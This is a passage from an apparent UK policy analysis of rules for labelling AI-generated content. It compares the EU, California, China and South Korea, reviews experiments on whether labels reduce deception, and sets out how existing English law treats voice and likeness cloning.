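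There is a reasonable case for that order, because labelling technology changes quickly and a law that named a particular technique could soon be out of date. But platforms have had voluntary commitments for some time, and Indicator's audits found that they often fail to keep them. A threat to regulate also needs a deadline and a definition of failure. The government set neither when it adopted the voluntary part of the idea in March.

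### The EU divides the duty between AI companies and publishers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places duties on two groups. A *provider*, the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must make sure the system's images, video, audio and text carry a machine-readable mark that people can detect. A *deployer*, an organisation or person that uses an AI system professionally, must tell the audience, in a way people can see or hear, when it publishes a deepfake. It must also label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

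Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

Providers don't have to mark content when AI only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the original. The Commission asks whether an edit materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent. Fixing red-eye, levelling a horizon and correcting grammar are exempt. Edits that aren't exempt include swapping a face, changing someone's body shape or skin colour, and removing a person in a way that changes what a picture shows. This test works better for the riot photo than a rule based on the amount of AI used. But the provider of an editing program that can make both kinds of edit must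 either sort users' edits or mark all of them, and photographers dislike the second option.

An image, video or recording needs the visible label if it resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented person counts. The requirement applies even if the publisher didn't intend to deceive anyone. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't need the label, because nobody would take it for real.

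Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to check the facts, so a spell-check alone isn't enough. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional reasons has no duty to label it. Earlier in the year, Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, described draft guidelines that might have required individuals to disclose deepfakes they publicly spread on matters of public interest. The final guidelines exempt deepfakes that people share on social media in a personal capacity, unless they regularly earn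 money from the activity.

Platforms that only carry other people's content aren't deployers either. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks and labels but did not require it. The very largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks, and marking deepfakes prominently is one way they may do so. So if a private individual in Lyon had posted the flood picture, OpenAI would have had to mark it, but nobody would have had a specific duty to show viewers a label.

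### The distinction the EU tried to write down

The first draft of the EU's code of practice, in December 2025, required publishers to classify deepfakes and published text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final code of 10 June 2026 dropped this classification, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). It kept a similar distinction in a set of three optional icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic one that links to further information.

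*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary on the second draft, argues that the EU could not decide in time at what point content becomes "AI-generated". The July guidelines partly answer this objection with long lists of edits that do and don't need a mark, but they still leave many cases to individual judgement, as Garina had predicted. Britain's labelling taskforce may find this discouraging, because many consultation respondents asked for the distinction that the EU's experts drafted and then abandoned. A definition based on whether an edit changes the meaning looks more workable than one based on how much of the work a machine did.

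The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law. It generally calls for at least two layers of machine-readable marking and requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Commission's published list of AI companies did not include xAI, Midjourney or the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Article 50 applies to companies whether or not they sign, if they offer their systems in the EU or people there use the output.

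Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a law amending the Act, came into force days earlier and delayed one of its duties. Companies whose AI systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay didn't cover the duty to label deepfakes, which has applied to publishers since August. Both duties are now in force.

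A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### California starts with the largest AI companies

California's AI Transparency Act requires AI companies whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio that their systems create. The mark must identify the company and the system and give the date of creation. Where technically feasible, it must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The companies must also give users the option of adding a visible label, and run a free public detection tool.

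These duties do not cover text. The definition of a generative AI system mentions text, but legislators removed it from the provisions that impose the duties, as LexBlog points out. The Act also does not require the person who publishes the content to label it. People browsing the web will therefore notice little difference for now, and Senator Josh Becker acknowledges in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* that sites will "look much the same".

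California's Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but amendments in 2025 moved the date to 2 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The date in Becker's title is a day early. The amendments also extended the Act beyond AI companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check the content they distribute for machine-readable provenance data and show users a label when they find it. From the same month, sites that host AI systems for others may not knowingly offer one that leaves out the required marks, according to CalMatters. Requirements for camera and phone manufacturers begin in 2028.

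The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that left a single failure uncorrected for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is a trivial sum for the largest AI companies, though a court might find more than one violation a day. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can bring a case, so a person deceived by an unmarked fake cannot sue under the Act.

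### China and South Korea

China has the broadest of the four schemes. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, took effect in January 2023, and more detailed labelling measures and technical standards followed in September 2025. AI services must add a label that users can plainly see or hear, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that gives the service's name or code. The rules also apply to platforms and to people who use AI, and nobody may tamper with a label. Stricter requirements apply where content might confuse the public.

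South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes companies that provide AI services responsible for labelling. They must tell users in advance if content is wholly or partly AI-generated. When a system produces sound, images or video that people would struggle to tell from real ones, the company must make clear to users that they are AI-generated. For artistic and creative works, it can do so in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment.

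These descriptions come from the UK government's March report, which does not mention penalties in either country or any general exceptions to the Chinese rules. This is surprising in a document meant to help ministers choose a policy, because a labelling duty with a token fine is very different from one with a heavy fine.

### Five cases under the four laws

The table shows how each scheme applies to five pieces of content. The Chinese and South Korean columns are less precise than the others because the March report covers those laws only briefly.

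| Case | EU | California | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented news photograph | Hidden mark from the AI company; visible label if a professional publishes it | Hidden mark if the AI company is large enough | Visible label and hidden mark | Clear notice from the AI service |
| Retouched portrait | Nothing for light edits; hidden mark for a substantially changed face or body | Unclear | Unclear for light edits | Unclear for light edits |
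| Film dubbed in the actors' cloned voices | Hidden mark; discreet disclosure by the film company | Hidden mark if the AI company is large enough | Audible or visible label and hidden mark | Notice that doesn't spoil the film |
| Song in a cloned voice | Hidden mark; discreet disclosure if a professional publishes it | Hidden mark if the AI company is large enough | Audible or visible label and hidden mark | Notice that doesn't spoil the song |
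| Chatbot-written news article | Hidden mark; visible label unless a person reviews it and someone takes editorial responsibility | Nothing | Visible label and hidden mark | Probably only advance notice to the chatbot's user |

The portrait is the least certain case. In California, the hidden mark applies to content that an AI system "created", according to the Senate committee, but according to the UK government's summary, the Act also covers content a system has modified. A portrait that someone has only smoothed with AI may or may not need the mark. In the EU, a photographer who lightens the picture does not have to do anything, but if the photographer uses AI to slim the sitter, the software company must mark the file. If the photographer publishes that portrait professionally and it would mislead viewers about the sitter's appearance, it probably needs a visible label as well.

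Whether the film company must disclose the AI dubbing depends on whose voice the audience hears. The Commission treats digital replicas of actors and simulated performances as deepfakes, which would include a French soundtrack in an English actor's cloned voice. It doesn't regard an AI voice for a fictional character as a deepfake if nobody is misled about who is speaking, so the company wouldn't have to disclose a cartoon fox's synthetic voice. The maker of the voice software would probably still have to mark the audio. In California, a specialist dubbing service might have no duty because it has too few users.

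The EU's disclosure rule for a song with a cloned voice depends on why someone published it. A record label or a musician who earns a regular income from uploads must disclose the clone, but a teenager who posts a song for fun need not. This distinction may matter little to the singer whose voice they copied. Labelling the song gives the singer no control over it, and the Commission states that labelling an unlawful deepfake doesn't make it lawful.

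A publisher in the EU can avoid labelling the news article by having an editor check it properly. This protects newspapers that use AI carefully, but readers then can't tell how much of an article was AI-generated. An automated site that publishes hundreds of unchecked articles a day has to label them, but is probably the least likely to do so.

### What foreign rules already do for people in the UK

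The March report acknowledges that British users may benefit when companies adopt measures to satisfy other countries' laws. This is already happening to some extent for pictures, sound and video from the largest AI companies, because marking every file is easier than working out where each one will end up. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners on marking content, so a British user's picture may well carry Google's watermark even if another company's AI generated it.

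The benefit is unreliable. For example, Anthropic watermarks text worldwide and OpenAI does not. The large platforms will face a similar choice when California's display duty begins in January. Instagram could show the new notices to everyone or only to people in California, and no British regulator could object if it showed them only in California.

Checking whether a picture is AI-generated should become easier. The EU's code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's tool separately. Detection must generally be free. Neither requirement guarantees that people in the UK can use the detectors, but a company would gain little by blocking access.

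British publishers also have duties under EU rules. The European Commission says a business outside the EU must label a deepfake if it foresees that people in the EU will see it, and gives posting on the globally accessible internet as an example. On that reading, a Manchester company that uses an AI-generated likeness of a celebrity in an online advert may already need to label it. The rule would be difficult to enforce against a firm with no presence in the EU, though, and many small British publishers have probably never heard of it.

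### Options for a UK rule

The government's current plan, voluntary good practice, would cost companies the least. It would probably change little about how large AI companies mark their output, since they have already signed a more detailed code for the EU. A British code would be more useful on matters that the EU has left vague, such as how a platform should describe a photo that a person took and then edited with AI. Ministers could also attach the threat that AI Governance Limited suggested, but to make it credible they would need to set a date and a measurable test, such as the share of marked posts that each platform labels in an independent audit.

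Ministers could instead copy the EU's marking duty for AI companies. The extra cost would be small for companies that already comply in Europe, and the government has said it doesn't want to duplicate other countries' work. The duty would give a British regulator a rule to enforce, and would probably make OpenAI turn on its text watermark for UK users. A small British developer that doesn't sell to the EU would face new costs. California's threshold of a million users would exempt it, but would also exempt a niche voice-cloning tool that does a lot of damage with few customers. The duty also wouldn't stop people from running freely downloadable models on their own computers and removing the marks. California's rule for hosting sites makes such models somewhat harder to find, but doesn't affect copies people already have.

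A duty on publishers to label realistic fakes is closer to what Pact wanted and targets deception directly. It would need exceptions for film and satire, and a regulator willing to decide what counts as satire. The hardest choice would be whether to include private individuals. A law that exempts them, as the EU's does, would not cover the flood picture and many other hoaxes. Without that exemption, millions of people could break the law by sharing a joke about a politician, and the authorities would have to choose which of them to pursue. Respectable publishers would comply either way, and some readers might then assume that anything without a label is real.

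The remaining option is to require platforms to display the marks they find, as California will from January. Some respondents to the UK consultation suggested similar rules, limited to social media or news sites. This would address the audits' finding that platforms received marked files and showed viewers nothing. Regulators would have few companies to supervise, and those companies will soon have to build the system for California. Without rules on wording, platforms would label photographers' retouched portraits "AI". The duty would be weak where files had already lost their marks, unless platforms had to look for watermarks as well as metadata. It would probably not cover private messages, so the flood picture could still reach the family group chat without a notice.

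## Whether labels protect people from deception

None of these rules would prevent much deception if people overlooked or ignored labels. In the March statement, Kendall said only that labelling "may" help against disinformation and harmful deepfakes. Researchers have now run enough experiments to test that claim, and the answer depends on what people expect a label to change. The uncle in the group chat could notice that the flood picture is AI-made and still believe that the station has flooded, or he could disbelieve it and forward it as a joke. Noticing, believing, being persuaded and sharing are separate outcomes, and labels affect some much more than others.

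### Noticing that content is AI-made

People often miss labels. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 UK adults the same real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original press photograph, with or without the photographer's credit. Others saw a closely matched AI image, either unlabelled or with a caption saying it was AI-generated using OpenAI's DALL·E.

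The researchers then asked whether the picture was AI-generated. Among people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47% said yes, compared with 46% of those who saw the unlabelled AI image, so people couldn't tell the two apart. Adding the credit to the real photograph only reduced the wrong answers to 43%. Of the two additions, only the AI label clearly improved recognition.

People recognised the origin of content much more often when researchers stated it directly. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told some participants that an expert AI model had written the text, and 95% of them believed the label. People also tend to trust labels that are wrong. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that an AI label on a political image made viewers think humans had played less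 part in creating it, whether or not the image came from AI.

### Believing the claim

A label can also make people doubt what a picture appears to show, though the effect is small for still images. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. In the first experiment, a small "AI-Generated" banner under the image reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw the banner was more sceptical than about 56% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect.

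In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge the claims in 24 posts. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, and some participants saw the words "AI-Generated" in the corner of the AI images. People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't, so the label prevented about one in six mistakes on these posts. Participants knew they had to spot false claims, and the label might have helped more if they had been less suspicious.

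Explicit warnings before deepfake videos seem to protect people better, but many still rely on the video. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in the UK a video in which a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Some saw a deepfake and others a real recording of the actor, with or without a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

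Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 88% (49 of 56) concluded from it that the influencer had eaten the burger, compared with 56% (28 of 50) of those who saw it with the warning. Of the 30 warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake, half still relied on it. Two American experiments, in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe, had similar results.

These groups were small. The case was also invented, and Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that some participants treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to follow. A follow-up paper, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, reports two larger UK experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run, also fictional, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver.

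The warning, which also said that the content was "likely to be false", lowered ratings of the politician's guilt. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in those ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, leaving aside variation due to the other factors tested. But warned viewers still thought the politician guiltier than people who had read about the crash but seen no video. This may be because people dislike gaps in a story. If the witness is fake, nobody knows who was driving, and the politician is the only suspect viewers have been given.

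There is some evidence of the same problem outside invented court cases. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

The drop from 88% to 56% is far larger than the three-point gain for labelled images, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the wording alone. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself on the screen for at least five seconds, so a small tag under an Instagram video would probably have less effect.

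### Being persuaded by AI-written arguments

Labels seem to barely reduce how persuasive an argument is. In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

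Reading a message raised support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. So the label might have removed up to about a sixth of the message's effect, but it probably removed less and may have removed none. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes a similar pattern for a news article about a policy. The label made readers think the article was less accurate and the policy less interesting, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy.

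This isn't very surprising, because an argument for paying athletes may be just as good whoever wrote it. Learning that a photograph of a flood came from AI, by contrast, removes the reason to believe it, since a photograph is evidence only if someone took it at the scene. The experiment also favoured the AI messages, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in them and called the model an "expert". A plain label on a false message might have more effect. But these results give ministers little reason to expect labels to do much against organised campaigns that fill the internet with plausible AI-written opinion.

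### Sharing it

The evidence on sharing is mixed. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on how willing people said they were to share the post (−0.04 and −0.07 standard deviations). Sanderson and colleagues also found no effect on how willing people said they were to engage with political images.

However, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label reduced willingness to share news headlines among 4,976 people in the US and UK. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect for political news posts, in two experiments with 11,044 people. People may share a striking picture because it's funny or beautiful, but they have little reason to share a headline that isn't true. That would explain some of the disagreement between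 studies, but not the results for news posts with images.

All four of these studies asked people what they would do. Adena and colleagues instead offered their UK readers a newsletter from the site that had published the article, and measured how many signed up. Between 36.5% and 39.3% did so in every group, so neither the AI image nor its label made a noticeable difference. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to subscribe, even when it was a real photograph. This doesn't prove that the belief put them off, because people who already distrusted the site may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI.

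*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which engagement fell for labelled content, and warns that this could discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. If a label makes viewers less likely to believe a humiliating deepfake but no less likely to share it, it only partly helps the person depicted, because the video continues to circulate.

### Describing how content was made or warning that it misleads

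"AI-generated" is a *process label*, which describes how content was made. "Misleading" and "false" are *harm labels*, which warn that content may deceive people. Tools and platforms can add a process label automatically when they find metadata or a watermark, without knowing whether the content is true. To put a harm label on the flood picture, somebody would have to find out whether Leeds station had flooded. That takes longer and costs more, and the checker may face accusations of bias.

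Process labels serve transparency and suit people who want to know where a picture came from. They are a poor substitute for judging whether something is deceptive, because an audiobook in an actor's licensed voice would carry the same label as a scammer's clone of that voice. A genuine photograph of an old flood in another city would carry no label, even if someone posted it as a picture of Leeds today. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should reflect both what was changed and whether the change matters to the audience.

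Wittenberg and colleagues compared the two approaches. In their first experiment, a "Manipulated" label, for media that someone had "altered, manipulated, or fabricated", reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as an "AI-Generated" label. A "False" label that mentioned independent fact-checkers reduced it by 0.23, though this effect was not reliably different from that of the AI label. The "Manipulated" and "False" labels also reduced how willing participants said they were to share the media, but the AI label did not. In the second experiment, a combined label stating that AI had generated the image and that it "could mislead people" reduced belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants found the AI label much better than a "Misleading" label at explaining how the image was made.

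A German experiment seems to contradict this, but both labels it tested disclosed the use of AI. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts in April 2025, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labels headed "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered the images' perceived authenticity almost equally, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The smaller text under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media. The results therefore suggest that adding a warning to an AI label made little difference, at least to whether people believed the pictured event happened.

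The March statement names disinformation and harmful deepfakes as problems because of the harm they do, but the taskforce is looking at best practice for labelling AI-generated content, which concerns how content was made. The taskforce could recommend both an automatic label on most AI content, showing that AI was used, and a stronger warning on posts that someone has confirmed are deceptive. The warning would need fact-checkers as well as software.

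### True posts that people doubt and unlabelled posts that they trust

Many people seem to judge whether a post is true by whether it has an AI label. This helps when the labelled post is false, but people may also doubt true posts that are labelled, and trust false posts that aren't because others are. The evidence is stronger for the effect on true posts.

| Study | True content with a label | Unlabelled content seen alongside labels |
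|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Believed less | False claims with human-made images believed more |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Believed less | Seemed more authentic |
| Altay and Gilardi | Believed less | No such effect |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Not tested | Seemed slightly more authentic, but no clear change for AI images alone |
| Sanderson and colleagues | No change in perceived truth | Almost no change for AI images |

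People can doubt true content labelled "AI-generated" without taking the label to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi found that the AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy only a third as much as a "false" label did. Their participants assumed that AI had written the whole story without human supervision, so a more precise label might reduce the effect. This matters to the photographers who fear that a retouched picture will look machine-made.

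Wrong labels can do more damage. In one of their American experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a genuine video of the official's confession, and the share of viewers who relied on the video fell from 90% to 66%. In the UK experiment, the share fell from 83% to 79%, a difference that could have been due to chance. A politician filmed doing something wrong would have an interest in getting the genuine video labelled as a deepfake.

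Other evidence suggests that labels may not help. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study of text in which labels had no significant effect on the perceived accuracy of either accurate or inaccurate articles. The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people in which labels on science posts made misinformation more credible and correct information less so. That result is surprising and comes from a fairly small sample, and the larger studies of false images suggest the opposite.

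The extra trust in unlabelled content is partly justified, because only authentic photographs clearly gained trust in the German experiment. Sanderson and colleagues think two reactions cancel out for unlabelled AI images. Some viewers take the missing label as a sign that an image is real, but seeing labels elsewhere makes viewers more suspicious in general.

More worryingly, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels on AI images became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Those photographs were correctly unlabelled, so labelling AI content perfectly would not remove the problem.

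Overall, labels made their participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, and FA is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims at the same rate scores zero, and someone who accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones scores about 0.5. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is better evidence that labels failed to improve judgement than that they harmed it.

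Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on the share of AI images that are labelled. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a process label lowered an AI image's perceived authenticity by about 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, while exposure to labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019. If a platform labelled 14 of every 100 AI images, the rate Indicator measured on Instagram in March, the labelled images would lose a combined 1.3 points or so of perceived authenticity and the other 86 would gain about 1.6. AI images would therefore become slightly more believable overall. The two effects would cancel out if the platform labelled about 17% of AI images.

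This is only an illustration. The estimated gain for AI images alone was 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Using that figure would reverse the result for Instagram. The gain would probably also be smaller on a platform with few labels. At the one-third rate that Indicator found on TikTok, labels come out ahead with either figure.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments took participants about ten minutes or less. Over months, people might learn what labels mean and use them better, or stop noticing them, as happens with cookie notices. The earlier experiments may also be out of date. Wittenberg and colleagues tested their labels in 2023, when many Americans had little experience of generative AI.

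The researchers also did not test a feed in which most items carry a label. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, at most half the posts had a label, and in the German study a quarter did. If China's rules work as written, or if platforms label every photo touched up with AI, users could see labels on nearly everything. They would then learn little about any particular post from its label, and might treat the few unlabelled posts as verified.

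Some of the Americans in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues said they did not notice the label at first, even though they had only one post to look at. In a real feed, people scroll past dozens of posts in a minute. The participants in these experiments were people who take surveys online, and only 0.5% of those in the German study were 65 or over. The experiments used text, images and video, so they provide little evidence about cloned voices on the telephone, where there is nowhere to put a visible label.

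The largest gap is that researchers decide which fakes get a label in an experiment, whereas a real fraudster can avoid labels altogether. The benefits measured here therefore apply only to fakes that somebody catches or that people publish without trying to hide their origin.

### Public demand for labels

People like labels despite these weaknesses. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real social media platforms, and 14% did not. These participants lived in the US or the EU and had just spent ten minutes looking at labels, so the figure is at best a rough guide to British opinion. Neither the government's copyright consultation nor its events for young people sampled the British public.

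The same participants readily doubted the labels they saw. Among those who had seen only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although the question may have prompted that answer. Most also expected users to lose trust in a labelling system if they discovered even rare mistakes.

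## What existing UK law offers a person who has been copied

Labelling a voice as artificial does not give the person copied any power to stop the copy. They need a legal claim for that, and UK law has none designed for the purpose. Lord Justice Kitchin (2015), in *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr*, confirmed that English law has no "image right" that would let celebrities control the use of their name or picture. Other people have no such right either. Kitchin quoted Lord Walker's earlier statement that nobody, "whether celebrity or nonentity", could complain simply of being photographed.

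Someone whose voice or face has been copied must therefore find some other legal wrong that the copying involves. Eight civil claims might apply, but Parliament and the courts developed them all to deal with other problems, such as bootleg records and dishonest traders. Some replicas, especially sexual ones, are also criminal, but the person copied does not control a prosecution.

To compare the claims, suppose a British mattress company runs an online advertisement using a voice it cloned without permission. The voice could belong to a film star, a professional voice actor whose name the public doesn't know, or a primary school teacher who once posted a video of herself chatting at a school fair. All three would be easy to clone. The campaign group Save Our Voices says it now takes about three seconds to clone a voice convincingly, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back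 UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026).

### Copyright

Copyright protects works, such as a sound recording, a film, or the words and music of a song. The claimant must own the copyright or hold an exclusive licence, and must show that the defendant copied the whole work or a substantial part of it. A voice isn't a work, and if an AI system uses a singer's voice to sing something new, the result normally contains no part of an existing recording, so the claim fails.

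The best-known example is "Heart on My Sleeve", the "fake Drake" song that appeared on streaming services in April 2023. Its AI-generated vocals imitated Drake and The Weeknd, and it drew more than nine million views and streams before the services took it down, according to the UK government's March report. People listened because of the two famous voices, which copyright does not protect.

Copyright works much better against someone who reuses an actual recording. In June 2026 the High Court ruled for the owners of *Peppa Pig* without a full trial, after the Vietnamese makers of a rival cartoon, *Wolfoo*, copied audio clips from the series (Solicitors Journal's *Hasbro v Sconnect*). Simkins' *Oh, dear!* (2026) reports that the judgment covered only the confirmed matches between the two soundtracks. If a rival generated new audio in Peppa's voice, there would be no such matches.

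Even when there is copying, the person imitated seldom owns the copyright. It first belongs to the producer of a sound recording or the photographer who took a picture. In the Rihanna case, the photographer had licensed the picture to the shop that was selling it on T-shirts, so copyright favoured the shop.

Cloning a voice requires copying recordings of it first, which may infringe copyright even if the finished clone doesn't. But UK copyright law covers only copying in the UK, and the claim again belongs to whoever owns the recordings. Oddly, this probably favours the teacher in the mattress advertisement. She filmed her own video, so she probably owns its copyright, while the star and the voice actor probably don't own the films and audiobooks from which a company would take their voices.

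### Performers' rights and moral rights

Performers have separate rights under Part 2 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. They can object if somebody records their live performance, or copies or distributes a recording of it, without consent. The rights generally last 50 years, or 70 for a released sound recording. The Act covers dramatic and musical performances, variety acts and readings of literary works, so the teacher probably has no performers' rights in her chat at the school fair.

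Performers' rights apply to recordings of a performance, not to its style or content. An impressionist doesn't infringe them, and neither does an AI system that generates a new performance in the same voice.

That limit would have been a problem for Stephen Fry, whose voice somebody cloned with AI to narrate a documentary without his permission. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the voice came from Fry's Harry Potter audiobooks. Reading a novel aloud is a protected performance, so Fry might have had a claim over the copies of his recordings used to build the clone, if he still held his rights and the copying took place in the UK. He would have struggled to object to the narration itself, because he had never performed it. Many performers couldn't sue even over the copies, because their contracts transfer these rights to a producer.

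Moral rights stay with the performer, who can waive them but not transfer them. One is the right to be named as the performer, which the performer must first assert in writing. The other is the right to object to a distortion of a performance that damages the performer's reputation. This right applies to live broadcasts and sound recordings but not to films. It could help an audiobook narrator if somebody used AI to change the words in a real recording, but not an actor whose film scene somebody altered. It doesn't help against the mattress advertisement, which is entirely new rather than an altered performance. The right to be named doesn't help there either, because the star is unlikely to want a credit. Authors and film directors can also object when somebody falsely credits them with a work, but performers have no equivalent right.

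### Registered trade marks

A trade mark is a registered sign that identifies the business behind a product or service. Its owner can sue a business that uses the same sign, or a confusingly similar one, in the course of trade. People have registered names and signatures, and sometimes more unusual signs. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, mentions the runner Mo Farah's "Mobot" victory pose and the portraits of two Dutch models. The darts player Luke Littler has sought protection for his face, according to Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026).

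Nobody can register a voice itself as a trade mark, only a particular recording that customers associate with one business. CMS's *When AI steals your voice, UK law is silent* (2026) reports that Taylor Swift has applied to register the phrases "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift". Registration might stop an advertisement that opened with the same greeting, but probably not one in which her cloned voice said "You'll sleep better tonight". A trade mark also gives its owner no claim over a fake that someone makes for fun or out of spite, with no commercial purpose.

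### Passing off

Celebrities have had most success with passing off, a claim that judges developed to stop businesses from misrepresenting their goods as somebody else's. The claimant must have *goodwill*, roughly a reputation that brings in customers. The defendant must have made a misrepresentation that is likely to deceive those customers and that has damaged the goodwill or is likely to damage it.

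The first successful UK claim over a false celebrity endorsement concerned a doctored photograph. Talk Radio altered a picture of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone so that he seemed to be listening to a radio with the station's name on it, according to Lockyear in *Intellectual property law*. The station put the picture on a brochure for potential advertisers. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), Mr Justice Laddie held that this was passing off, even though Irvine wasn't in the radio business. He said that a claimant must have had a significant reputation at the time, and that a "not insignificant" part of the claimant's market must have understood the defendant to be saying that the claimant had endorsed the product. The result would almost certainly have been the same if the station had made the picture with an AI image generator.

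The Rihanna case was harder, because the picture was genuine and nobody had said she approved of anything. In March 2012 Topshop began selling a T-shirt with a large photograph of her on it. In *Fenty v Arcadia* (2013), Mr Justice Birss found for her on facts that few other claimants could match. She had worked with Gucci and Armani and was a style icon to many young women. Topshop had run a competition to win a shopping appointment with her, and had tweeted about her visit to its Oxford Circus store a week or two before the T-shirt went on sale. The photograph also looked like publicity for her latest album. Birss concluded that many of her fans would think she had authorised the T-shirt and would buy it partly for that reason.

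Topshop appealed and lost. Kitchin agreed with Birss but stressed how much a claimant has to prove. The goods must in effect "tell a lie", and the lie must influence people's decision to buy. A famous face on a product doesn't automatically do either. Kitchin cited an earlier case about Elvis Presley toiletries, which people bought because they had Elvis's name on them, not because they thought his estate had made them. One of the other two appeal judges thought Rihanna needed both her past link with Topshop and that particular photograph to win, according to RPC's *Court of Appeal confirms Rihanna's image protected*.

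The singer Dua Lipa is suing Samsung over the use of her picture on a television box. She brought the claim in California, where such cases can be much easier because people have a right to control commercial uses of their likeness. The law firm Withers reports that fans had written online that her picture influenced their decision to buy. In England that evidence would help but would not be enough on its own, because a fan might buy the television for the picture without believing that Lipa had recommended it.

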